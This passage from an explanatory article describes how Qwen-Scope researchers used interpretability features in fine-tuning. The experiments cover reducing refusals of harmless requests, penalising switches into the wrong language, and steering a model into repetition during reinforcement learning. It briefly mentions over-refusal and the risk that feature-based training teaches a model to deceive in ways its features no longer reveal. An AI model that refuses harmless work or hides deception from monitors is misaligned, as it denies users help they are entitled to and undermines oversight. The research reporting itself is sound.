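Training on the examples written for missing features worked almost as well overall as training on a set 15 times the size. But the whole improvement came from the model refusing fewer harmless requests. It complied with slightly more harmful requests than it did after training on either of the other small sets.

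Another experiment tackled replies that switch to the wrong language. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on good replies but gives it no explicit signal that switching is wrong. The researchers noticed that the feature for the unwanted language tends to get stronger in the few tokens before a switch, so they added a penalty to the training loss whenever the feature rose above its usual average. If the average is 0.5 and the feature reaches 2, the penalty is 1.5 times a chosen weight. Below 0.5 there is no penalty.

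With the larger of two training sets, this cut unwanted switches to Chinese in Qwen3-1.7B from 0.81% of replies to 0.22%. In Qwen3-8B it cut them only from 0.96% to 0.66%, and two simpler methods did almost as well, both reaching 0.70%. The gain over simpler methods was clearer for Korean. Scores rose on some general benchmarks and fell on others.

Anthropic avoids training directly on feature strengths because a model might learn to deceive in a way its features no longer reveal. That is less of a danger here because developers can check whether the training worked by looking for Chinese in the replies, without relying on the feature.

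The researchers couldn't use the same penalty against endless repetition, where a model gets stuck repeating itself. The features for it were also active when the model repeated something for a good reason, such as copying out the options in a multiple-choice question. They used steering during reinforcement learning instead:

1. Have the model write several replies to the same prompt in the normal way.
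2. Strengthen a repetition feature while it writes one more, so that this reply is likely to get stuck.
3. Score all the replies with the usual reward.
4. Train the model to favour the replies with higher scores.

Endless repetition seldom comes up in ordinary training, so the extra reply gives the model an example of what to avoid. In three Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters, repetition fell much faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers had first tried to steer the model into writing better replies, but steering couldn't make it reason correctly and sometimes made the text less fluent. Lost fluency doesn't matter when the reply is meant as a bad example. They compared the method only with training that had no such examples, so an easier way of making the model repeat itself might have worked as well.

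*Qwen-Scope* doesn't claim that Alibaba used any of these methods on a model it released. The training experiments started with base models or with models the researchers had lightly fine-tuned for the purpose. The benchmark study used checkpoints from in-house pretraining, so the researchers had access to models still in development, but they don't report that anyone changed a test suite as a result. The team that makes Qwen wrote the paper, so it could easily adopt the methods if they proved useful, and Alibaba might not announce that it had.

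### Meta and xAI

There is less evidence about Meta. A group there has trained transcoders that work with the circuit-tracer library, but this is research on the method and doesn't establish that Meta uses the method to train or check its products. It is also unclear whether xAI uses SAEs on its Grok models.
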